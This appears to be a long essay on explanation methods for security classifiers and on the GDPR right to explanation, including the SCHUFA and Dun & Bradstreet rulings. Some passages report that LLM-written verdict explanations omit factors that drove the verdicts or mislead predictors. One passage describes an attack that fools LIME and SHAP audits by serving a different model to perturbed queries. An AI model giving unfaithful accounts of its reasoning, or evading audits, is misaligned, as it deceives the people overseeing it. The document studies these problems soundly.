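### Tests of faithfulness and stability

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) tests whether such explanations are accurate by running six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

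LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which was designed for security, run inputs through the network and observe the scores without looking inside it. The other three use the network's internal parameters. The simplest, Gradients, measures how sensitive the score is to each feature. Integrated Gradients adds up this sensitivity as the input changes step by step from a blank one to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the layers, dividing the score until each input feature has a share.

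Faithfulness was tested by deleting the features that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how quickly the network's score for its original verdict fell. If the explanation is right, the score should drop sharply. Stability was tested by explaining the same input several times and counting how many of the top features reappeared. The table gives averages over the four networks.

| Method | Score left as top features are deleted (lower is better) | Top features that two runs share | Seconds per explanation |
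|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 100% | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 35% | 0.2 |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 28% | 4.8 |

An analyst who ran SHAP twice to find out why a file was malicious would usually get two mostly different lists of features. On the network that reads an app's raw instructions, two SHAP runs had less than 1% of their top features in common. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME only 500 altered copies per input, and some of these apps had hundreds of thousands of features. More copies should make the results steadier but would take longer to process. The deletion test has a weakness too, because an app with its top features deleted is also an unnatural input.

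Methods that rely on altered copies also failed on many harmless files. Only a few features make an app look malicious, so deleting features at random from a harmless app almost never changes the verdict, and the method has no changes to learn from. On the network that uses Drebin's features, this affected more than 65% of the data, and SHAP sometimes returned a list of zeros. Because a false negative is malware that the detector labeled harmless, an engineer investigating why it was missed may also get an empty explanation.

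An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. *Extending XReason* (2025) repeated SHAP on network-intrusion data and got identical results both times. It then compared SHAP and LIME with formal explanations, which use logic to find a smallest set of features that guarantees the model's verdict. The rankings agreed only weakly, with average correlations of 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the gap is expected, since finding a set of features that guarantees a verdict is different from dividing credit fairly among features. Still, someone who receives just one of these explanations will probably take it as *the* reason for the verdict.

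*EGAMA-RC* (2026) proposes treating an unstable explanation as a warning and handling the suspicious sample differently, even if the classifier is confident in its verdict.

All of this assumes that whoever produces the explanation is honest. Warnecke and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of the input. Because these copies look unlike real inputs, the model's owner can recognise them and use a different, more presentable model to respond. Only someone with access to the model could discover this, as with an honest error.

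### Faithful explanations of bad models

If the explanation of a model looks absurd, either the explanation method or the model may be wrong. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool for finding faults in the model. Trustee trains a small decision tree to imitate a complex model, and an expert then reads the tree. The tree explains the model as a whole, whereas SHAP and LIME explain single decisions.

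One published neural network distinguished VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic with almost no errors. Trustee produced a decision tree that matched the network's test results perfectly by checking three bytes, none of which had anything to do with VPNs. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the non-VPN recordings had, so the same byte position held different kinds of data in the two groups. The tree's main test checked a position that held a protocol number in one group and part of a network card's address in the other.

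The tree was also incomplete. When Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes in the VPN samples, the network was as accurate as before because it had other, similar shortcuts. Its accuracy fell to about chance only when they scrambled the first 128 of the 784 bytes. So an explanation can predict every result in a test and still leave out most of what the model relies on.

Another case concerned Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. Classifiers trained on a popular dataset detected it almost perfectly. The explanation showed that they relied on the size of the server's replies and, when that feature was missing, on timing. In the dataset's recordings, the attacker never closed the connection between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close it, and the classifier caught none of them.

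Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, applied Trustee to classifiers of Windows malware to study packing, which compresses or encrypts a program. Malware authors pack programs to hide their contents, but honest companies also do it to protect their code. In the first experiment, all the malware was packed and none of the harmless programs were. The most important feature in most runs was the text "QQSV", a common sequence of instructions from a Microsoft compiler read as letters. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless programs but, because packing had scrambled it, in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones.

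The researchers then added packed harmless programs until every file was packed. The classifier then relied on other signals, mainly fragments of digital signatures. Across all experiments, 85–90% of the features that Trustee ranked as important were unrelated to what the program does, although the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. A signature is arguably more than an artefact, since it is real evidence of who published a program. On a second dataset, a single feature accounted for nearly all the importance in most runs, but the feature differed each time. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the classifier depends on one clue at a time. The VPN case suggests that the imitating tree may instead have been too simple to show the other clues.

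For an engineer, such findings are probably the best argument for explanations, since in every case the problem had not shown up in the accuracy figures. If such a classifier blocks a developer's harmless program, a faithful explanation would be something like "your program lacks a certain compiler's instructions". This is true, but it gives the developer good grounds to object only if someone adds that the feature has nothing to do with malware.

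### Explanations that language models write

A large language model can classify a file as malicious and write a paragraph explaining why. It generates that paragraph as new text, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that the text describes what produced the verdict. *MARS* (2026) cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers.

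One test of an explanation is whether its statements about the file are true. *AsmRAG* (2026) broke 500 explanations of malware verdicts into 2,148 claims. Another language model judged 91.1% of them supported, 6.3% partly supported and 2.6% unsupported, and an experienced reverse engineer who checked 200 claims mostly agreed. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared explanations with the known course of an attack, and average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5 depending on the task. It scored only cases where the model had correctly spotted an attack, so the scores don't measure how convincing the explanations were for false alarms, which are most of what an analyst sees.

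A claim can be true of the file without having influenced the verdict. For example, a model might flag a program because of its file name and then write a correct paragraph about its network connections. The second kind of test therefore changes the input and checks how the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether the concepts that change a model's answer most are the ones its explanation mentions, and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) makes the model copy its evidence word for word from the input. It then scores the evidence alone, to test whether it is enough for the verdict, and the input without the evidence, to test whether the verdict depended on it. This applies Warnecke and colleagues' deletion test to text.

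*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It measures whether reading a model's explanation helps other models predict its behavior, and generally it does. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from small open models, were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them guessed wrong. These were general tests, with no attacker trying to confuse the model. If the 7% rate held in a SOC that handles 1,020 alerts a day, about 70 explanations a day would be highly misleading, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

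*MARS* avoids part of the problem by calculating the score outside the language model. The model only produces claims about the file, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule calculates the score from them. Anyone can repeat the calculation, as with Drebin. The claims can still be wrong, and the model may produce different ones the next time it is given the same file.

### Can an explanation help an attacker?

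In *SoK*, their survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) count attackers as a third audience for explanations, alongside a classifier's users and designers. They criticise researchers who give users explanations without considering that attackers may see them too.

There is little direct evidence on whether a malware classifier's explanations are true. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) describes an experiment with 6,000 malicious Windows files and a neural network that reads raw bytes. The researchers used SHAP to find the regions of each file that mattered most to the verdict. They then altered either those regions or random ones, while keeping the malware working. The files evaded detection significantly more often when the regions SHAP identified were altered.

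This shows that explanations contain information an attacker can use, but not that giving reasons to users is dangerous. The researchers had the network itself and computed a detailed map of every file, and a sentence like "this app sends text messages" reveals much less. Arp and colleagues discuss how attackers might lower Drebin's score. Their design also puts the whole list of weights on the phone, where a malware author could read it, so hiding the explanation would protect nothing.

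Secrecy is also a weak defence when an attacker can query the classifier. Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks using only the outputs of the original ones, then compared the explanations. About 70% of the top ten features were the same for the Android detector, and about 55% for the PDF detector. They did this to help auditors, but an attacker could do the same. The better defence is a classifier that is hard to evade even for someone who knows how it works, as *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) argues, using Drebin as its example. Learning the weights helps an attacker a lot if a few heavy ones decide the verdict, but much less if the verdict depends on many features that malware needs in order to function.

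The copying experiment assumes unlimited queries, which is realistic for an antivirus program that anyone can install. But a thief can query the bank's fraud classifier only by trying to steal from an account, and he may lose access to that account with each failed attempt. An explanation that mentions the new phone could save him many attempts, so the bank has a better argument for secrecy than the antivirus vendor, whatever the legal grounds for secrecy may be.

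## The dispute of 2016 to 2018 over whether the GDPR grants an explanation

From 2016 to 2018, legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles a customer to learn why her bank locked her account, or only how the bank's classifier works in general. They were all reading the same few passages. Article 22(3) lets her contest the lock, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71, which creates no duty by itself, mentions an explanation of the decision.

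### Goodman and Flaxman's claim

The dispute began with a short paper for machine-learning researchers. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They also wrote that fines could reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater.

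The legal argument was thin. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) points out that the first version relied on Recital 71. A revised version dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14, without discussing the identical wording in Article 15.

Goodman and Flaxman were clearer about what an explanation should contain. They said it should at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that a reader could tell which features matter most, or whether a loan model treats applicants from a minority differently. A bank could answer both questions without mentioning any individual customer. So although their abstract is about explaining a decision, an explanation of the system would meet the standard in the body of the paper.

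### The denial by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, posted their reply online in January 2017. They begin by separating what the bank explains (the system or the specific decision) from when it explains it (before or after the decision). For the locked account, this gives four combinations:

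| | How the system works | Why it reached this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lock | "We score the phone, the country and the payee" | Impossible, because there is no decision yet |
| After the lock | The same general description | "Your login scored 75: 30 for the phone, 25 for the country and 20 for the payee" |

People usually understand the right to explanation as a right to have a specific decision explained after it is made. Wachter and colleagues looked in three places in the GDPR for a duty to provide such an explanation and found none.

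They start with the safeguards in Article 22(3), which do not include an explanation. Recital 71 does include one, but in a 1989 judgment the Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". In their view, Article 22(3) is clear about the minimum a controller must do, so the recital has no ambiguity to resolve. They also object that regulators would be fining controllers for breaching a duty that no article states.

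The drafting history supports Wachter and colleagues, who conclude from it that the legislators deliberately made the explanation non-binding. The European Commission's proposal of 2012 contained no right to an explanation. A European Parliament report of 2013 put one in the article itself, which would have let people ask for a human to assess their case and for "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states, suggested putting the explanation in the recital instead, and the final text did so.

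The move also made the phrase harder to understand. In the Parliament's draft, "such assessment" clearly means the human's assessment, so the customer would have received the analyst's reasons for the decision reached on review. Recital 71 refers to "human intervention" instead, so it is unclear what "such assessment" means there. Goodman and Flaxman inserted "algorithmic" before "assessment" when they quoted the recital in their first version. Selbst and Powles inserted "human" when they quoted the Parliament's proposal. If "human" is also right for the recital, even a binding Recital 71 might give the customer only the analyst's reasons, not an account of how the classifier arrived at 75.

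Wachter and colleagues rejected Articles 13 and 14 as a source of a right to explanation because the bank must provide the information they require around the time it collects the data, before it has made a decision to explain. These articles also refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, but not to the safeguards in paragraph 3.

Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a customer can use it after the lock. Wachter and colleagues argue that its wording matches that of Articles 13 and 14 and so should have the same meaning. The phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and the German version refers to intended effects. If the legislators had wanted Article 15 to cover individual decisions, they could have used the recital's words, "an explanation of the decision reached".

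They also relied on how member states had applied the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people access to "knowledge of the logic involved". German law gave people a right to the main reasons for an automated decision and a separate right to the "logical structure" of the processing. The right to the reasons would have been unnecessary if the logic already included them. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA keep secret the weights and comparison groups behind its scores.

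The German judgment is weaker evidence than it looks because the court found that a person had made the decision and the software had only prepared it. The court therefore did not rule on how much of the logic a controller must disclose. By contrast, Austria's data protection commission considered in one decision that the logic could include the criteria and their weights, so that people could understand the result, though trade secrets might limit this.

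Wachter and colleagues conclude that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". Under this right, the customer can learn that the bank makes automated decisions and how the system works in general, as far as trade secrets allow. The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects.

Their paper is less categorical than its title. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought that courts might still find a right to explanation in Article 22(3) or Article 15, though they considered the Article 15 reading unlikely, and they recommended adding the right to Article 22(3). In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and Mittelstadt, this time with Russell, still wrote that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, and they proposed counterfactual explanations, which do not require opening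 up the model.

### The replies

Selbst and Powles thought that Wachter and colleagues had defined the right too narrowly and then refuted that narrow version. In their view, information about how a system works is also an explanation, so they saw no reason to call the right to it a mere right to be informed. They worried that the first company sued under these provisions would cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper to avoid its duties.

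In Selbst and Powles's own reading, the information has to be "meaningful" to the data subject, who is presumably not an engineer. A court should test this by asking what the information enables her to do, such as contest the decision under Article 22(3). At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to use her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, including to judge whether she has a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles do not prescribe a method of explanation, because a fixed rule, such as always listing the main factors, could rule out useful models that engineers can explain in another way. They accept that companies may have to give up a technology that cannot meet the standard.

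Both sides drew on translations. Selbst and Powles note that the French and Dutch versions of the GDPR require "useful" information, which supports a test based on what a person can do with the information. They give little weight to how German and Austrian authorities had interpreted the 1995 Directive, because it did not contain the word "meaningful".

They also reject the distinction between system and decision. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. A complete explanation of the system, combined with a person's data, therefore also explains the decision about that person, as with the bank's points table.

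This is correct, but neither side believed that the GDPR requires a complete explanation of the system. The practical question is whether a partial one is enough. Selbst and Powles say that a bare list of features is hardly an explanation. They also point out that the average importance of each feature can explain a lot to a typical person and nothing to an unusual one. Suppose a bank with a more complex classifier truthfully tells its customers that an unknown phone usually matters most. A customer who was using her old phone when the bank locked her account would not learn why from this.

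Their reply on timing works only for some classifiers. They argue that a controller that already has someone's data and can explain its model can also explain the result, even before it formally decides. This is true of a loan application, because the lender can run the model as soon as the applicant submits the form, but not of the bank's fraud classifier, because the login that will score 75 has not happened yet when the customer opens her account.

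Selbst and Powles consider the drafting history inconclusive. Negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and their failure to agree on an addition does not show what they thought the rest of the text meant. The negotiators may have left the explanation out of Article 22(3) because Articles 13 to 15 already covered it. Selbst and Powles find it odd that Wachter and colleagues dismissed Recital 71 as non-binding but used other recitals to argue that trade secrets limit the right.

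The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Selbst and Powles agree that Article 22 alone does not create a right to explanation, and derive the right from Articles 13 to 15. They leave open whether the controller must always tailor the explanation to the person or may give a general one that the person can use.

Malgieri and Comandé responded in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017) by using the term "legibility", meaning that information about an algorithm is both available and understandable to the person it concerns. A bank that published its source code would be transparent, but its customers could not read the code. Malgieri and Comandé interpret Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 together, and apply legibility both to how a system is built and to how the controller uses it. This also weakens the distinction between system and decision,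 because an account of how the bank uses the classifier can include what happened to a particular customer.

In *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, Brkan makes the most direct case for a right to an explanation after the decision. She argues that the Court of Justice could construct this right by combining several provisions. The Court did this in *Google Spain* in 2014, when it used two provisions of the 1995 Directive to create what is now known as the right to be forgotten. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, examined each provision separately.

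Brkan interprets the drafting history as a compromise in which the institutions disagreed about the right, kept it in the recital and so left the decision to the Court. She cites judgments in which the Court refused to use a recital against the clear wording of an article. She argues that an explanation would not contradict Article 22(3), because the article requires "at least" the safeguards it lists. Moerel and Storm make the same argument in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018). This argument shows that a court may add an explanation to the list, not that controllers already owe one.

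Brkan writes that the customer would ideally learn which data the controller used, which factors influenced the decision, how much each one counted, and why the controller reached the result. She expects that in practice, technical obstacles and trade secrets would limit people to a short text with the crucial reasons. In the bank's case, that might be a sentence about a new phone, a foreign country and a new payee, without the points.

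Some participants thought the dispute was too narrow. Moerel and Storm stress that a controller must be able to justify its criteria to a regulator, whether or not its customers have a right to hear them. Edwards and Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation is unlikely to be a complete remedy even where it applies.

### What it takes to contest a decision

The case for an explanation is strongest if the information required by Article 15(1)(h) is meant to support the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3). The text does not connect the two, since Article 15(1)(h), like Articles 13 and 14, refers to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3. Brkan replies that controllers owe the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for more. But those words only extend the duty to more decisions, without changing what the controller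 has to disclose about each one.

The argument from purpose is better. A customer can hardly dispute a decision without knowing its basis. Brkan says that without an explanation the right to contest would be an "empty shell", and the Article 29 Working Party also held that people need to understand a decision to challenge it. Wachter and colleagues themselves described this argument as a plausible route to a right to explanation.

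They also gave a reason for doubt, noting that under the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act of 1998, people could demand a new decision but had no means of assessing the old one. If contesting a decision only means demanding a new one, the customer can phone the bank, an analyst can check the login and lift the lock, and nobody has to explain the score. If it means showing that the decision was wrong, she needs to know that the bank counted a login from abroad, so that she can prove she was at home. Article 22(3) supports the second interpretation because it lists the right to contest separately from the right to human intervention, and the right to contest would add little if it only led to a new review by a person.

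Brkan relies on this link more than Selbst and Powles do, because she derives the content of the explanation mainly from what a person needs to express a view and contest the decision. Selbst and Powles use contesting as their main example, but a customer may also need information to correct her data or bring a discrimination claim, so their reading would hold without Article 22(3). The argument against a right to explanation depends on reading Articles 15 and 22 separately. If a court reads Article 15(1)(h) in light of the right to contest, the identical wording of Articles 13 and 14 no longer settles what the customer can learn after the lock.

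Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a law authorises, which leaves a gap for security tools. Suppose a national law allows banks to lock accounts automatically and provides safeguards other than a right to contest. A customer could not then rely on Article 22(3) to argue for an explanation, although Article 15(1)(h) would still apply.

### A ban or a right that people must invoke

The scholars also disagreed over whether Article 22(1) is a ban, as the Working Party reads it, or only a right to object. If it is a right to object, the bank may lock accounts automatically without an exception until a customer objects. Many customers would never object, because they don't know that a classifier is making the decisions.

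The 1995 Directive used similar words, and member states had implemented them differently. According to Wachter and colleagues, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and Ireland treated the provision as a general ban with some exceptions. In the United Kingdom, people had to ask the controller not to make automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues concluded that both interpretations were possible and urged legislators to write a clear ban.

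Reading Article 22(1) as only a right to object would also limit the right to explanation. A bank could then make automated decisions that fit none of the exceptions, as long as nobody objected. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would not apply to these decisions, and neither would any right to explanation that a court derived from those safeguards. A right to explanation based on Article 15(1)(h) would still apply, because the right of access does not depend on the exceptions.

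Brkan, following Mendoza and Bygrave, argued that the article should be read as a ban on solely automated decisions. If it were only a right to be invoked, a person who failed to invoke it would lose the safeguards, contrary to the article's purpose of protecting her. It would also be unclear whether invoking the right would stop the decision altogether or merely bring in a human. Brkan further points to the directive on data protection in criminal matters, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, which requires member states to prohibit such decisions. That comparison can also support the opposite view, because it shows that the legislators knew how to write a ban when they wanted one.

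According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the Court of Justice later settled the matter in favour of a ban in its SCHUFA ruling.

### What was left for the courts

Neither side could win the argument from the text alone, and the regulators' guidelines did not bind the courts. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, these questions were open, and the Court of Justice later took up several of them in two credit-scoring cases:

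- After a decision, does Article 15(1)(h) entitle a person to the reasons for it, or only to a description of the system?
- What makes information "meaningful"? It could be a list of factors, their weights, the formula, or a statement of what would have changed the result.
- Does the right to contest in Article 22(3), read with Recital 71, create a duty to explain even if Article 15 does not?
- Who decides whether a trade secret justifies withholding information, and does that person get to see the secret?
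- Is a decision solely automated if software calculates a score and a person then follows it?
- Does Article 22(1) prohibit automated decisions from the outset, or only once someone objects?

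## Two credit-scoring rulings: what the Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice answered most of these questions in two cases about credit agencies. One began when a bank in Germany refused a woman a loan, the other when a mobile phone company in Austria refused another woman a €10-a-month contract. Both companies had used an agency's score, and both agencies cited trade secrets when the women asked how they had calculated the scores.

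### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, tells lenders how likely a person is to repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. In July 2018 a woman identified in court papers as OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a model built specifically for TeamBank's loans. The bank classed that as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA's database showed no missed payments.

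OQ asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given OQ an explanation. TeamBank knew that it had refused her because of a low score but not how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA said that it had decided nothing. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

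The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22(1) of the GDPR. The article sets three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score was. Third, it must affect the person significantly. On this point the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

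The Court also argued that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank. The person scored would then be unable to demand reasons from the agency, and the bank "generally does not have" them.

The judges also read Article 22(1) as "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions to cover every score on which a lender draws strongly. The only possible basis for an exception in this case was a German law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this law qualified, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies create them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that without a valid law SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition. The German consumer federation vzbv reports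 that a bill to replace the provision had its first reading in May 2024 and stalled when the governing coalition collapsed.

### What this means for firms that sell risk scores

Suppose a security vendor collects device and login data from many banks and sells them a fraud score from 0 to 100 for each login. One bank freezes the account for several weeks whenever the score exceeds 90. The SCHUFA ruling concerns credit agencies, so applying it to this vendor is an inference. But the judges' reasoning does not depend on the score being about debt, and it seems to fit this case because the vendor calculates the score automatically from personal data and the bank nearly always follows it, to the customer's considerable harm.

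If the inference is right, the vendor's calculation is a decision under Article 22, and the vendor needs its own exception. It usually has no contract with the people whose logins it scores, and it cannot realistically ask a suspected thief for consent, so it will probably need a law that authorises the scoring. It must also explain its scoring, on request, to people who have never heard of it.

In an Austrian case, the credit agency KSV1870 sold a score to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which then turned a customer away. In September 2025, as the privacy group noyb (2025) reported, the Austrian supervisory authority found the score unlawful and barred KSV1870 from scoring the man again without his consent. The authority allowed the supplier's own automated decision. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* attributes the difference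 to the supplier's legitimate need to conclude contracts efficiently, which the agency did not share. KSV1870 had called its scores "merely recommendations", but this did not change the outcome. According to the decision, published by noyb, Article 14 also required the agency to tell the man about the scoring without being asked.

Many security products fall outside this reasoning. A file's score indicates whether a program is malicious and does not normally evaluate anyone's behaviour. If the vendor is only the bank's processor, the duties stay with the bank. A bank does not draw strongly on the score if its analysts overturn half the vendor's warnings.

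National courts have differed on how strong the reliance must be and who has to show it. The regional court in Bayreuth, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), presumed that a company that pays for scores is guided by them unless someone shows otherwise. Two Bavarian appeal courts were stricter in preliminary orders a few weeks later. OLG Nürnberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. OLG München, in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), refused an injunction to a claimant who had not shown that any decision rested largely on the score.

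Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the strict view in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a bad score could have led it to refuse him payment by invoice or instalments. A lower court ordered the agency to explain the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order because nobody had established that the company had taken any particular decision about him. So a person needs to know that a score has harmed her before she can demand reasons for it, and she may never find out if a web shop offers her only prepayment without saying why.

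### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the refused phone contract

The second case shows that an agency's answer can explain very little. A mobile phone company refused to conclude or extend a contract with CK because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford €10 a month. Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had made the assessment. CK asked for the logic involved, and the Austrian supervisory authority ordered the agency to provide it. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected everything it had not already told her.

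The scoring company had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that rated her credit standing as very good, although the phone company had refused her because of a profile that indicated the opposite.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). The agency sent CK nothing more. She applied to have the judgment enforced, but the city of Vienna, the enforcement authority, found that the agency had done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide exactly what information the agency had to give her.

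The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. She would also have needed other people's results to check that the agency was telling the truth, so the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, with names. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

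### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". "Meaningful" is translated as useful in Dutch, relevant in Romanian and significant in Spanish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both useful to the person and easy to understand. "Logic" is translated as procedure in Czech and principles in Polish. The judgment combines the two, requiring the controller to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to obtain a specific result.

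The Court held that the main purpose of the information required by Article 15 is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Brkan and others had argued for this link between Articles 15 and 22, which the GDPR's text does not state.

The judges concluded from this purpose and Recital 71 that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and "the result of that decision". The duty to explain lies in Article 15 and the recital only helps to interpret it, so the old objection that a recital cannot create a duty does not apply.

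The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, not Article 22(3), so a customer whose bank locks their account under an anti-fraud law should also have it, unless another law validly restricts it.

The judges ruled that a controller cannot satisfy the duty by handing over an algorithm or other complex formula, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A controller also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the system used. The agency must also explain why the "actual" profile differed from the one it had shown CK.

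Much of this came from the Advocate General's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024). An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes an answer that does not bind the judges. He cited Selbst and Powles for the idea that "meaningful" depends on what the person can do with the information. He went further than the judges later did in two respects. He wrote that the explanation should describe the method, the criteria and "their weighting", whereas the judgment does not say that the person must learn the weights. He also wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to check that the method and criteria had led to the result.

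The judges only partly addressed how people can check what an agency tells them. They pointed out that anyone can get a copy of their data under Article 15 and see whether it is correct. That would reveal a wrong address or an old debt, but not whether the agency had described its method truthfully. CK had good reason to care about the method, because the first description she received did not match the score the phone company acted on.

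### Trade secrets go to the authority or the court

Under an Austrian law, people generally had no right of access where access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state may not decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between the right of access and trade secrecy.

The Court requires a controller that considers part of the explanation a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, to hand the material to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It may disclose all of the material, some of it or, for a given document, none, but the person must learn something. The authorities' staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and EU trade-secret law lets courts restrict access to files and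 hearings.

Before this ruling, an agency could claim a trade secret and wait for the person to sue. Now it must show the secret to a regulator or court that can judge the claim. This only partly helps the person. The Vienna court had warned that if only the judge sees the formula, the person may be unable to check or contest the explanation. She has to trust that a regulator with enough time and technical skill has examined it.

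Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts, since a person cannot demand an algorithm that she would not understand. That seems right for a single request, but a rival or fraudster who collected thousands of detailed explanations could reconstruct much of a scoring model. The judges considered trade secrets and third parties' data, but not a controller that withholds its criteria so that criminals cannot evade them. A bank that did this would have to present it as protecting its other customers or rely on a national law that restricts access.

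### How authorities and national courts have applied the ruling

Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for the country's credit agencies that it expected a high standard from then on. A general description of the method would probably not be enough, and the answer would have to address the individual case. Agencies that invoked trade secrets would have to submit them, and those that did not explain could face fines.

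The first court test of the Luxembourg ruling came on 28 May 2025, when Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) decided a case similar to CK's that it had suspended to wait for the ruling. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an agency had answered a request in 2018 with three pages and had denied making automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores for the complainant (2.02 and a "traffic light" value of 2) in 2016 and 2018. The agency claimed trade secrets but did not say which information was secret, and it never submitted the material despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure it had actually applied and the purposes for which it used the data.

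The scores indicated "very good creditworthiness", so it is hard to see how they could have led anyone to refuse the complainant a contract. The request for the logic behind the scores might well have failed under the stricter test that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied a year later.

OQ's case returned to the Wiesbaden court, which decided it in late 2025 (PPC Land gives 19 November, the Saarland chamber of commerce 19 December). TeamBank argued that it also looked at income and existing debts, but the court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient, reasoning that lenders use special models because the standard score does not predict well enough.

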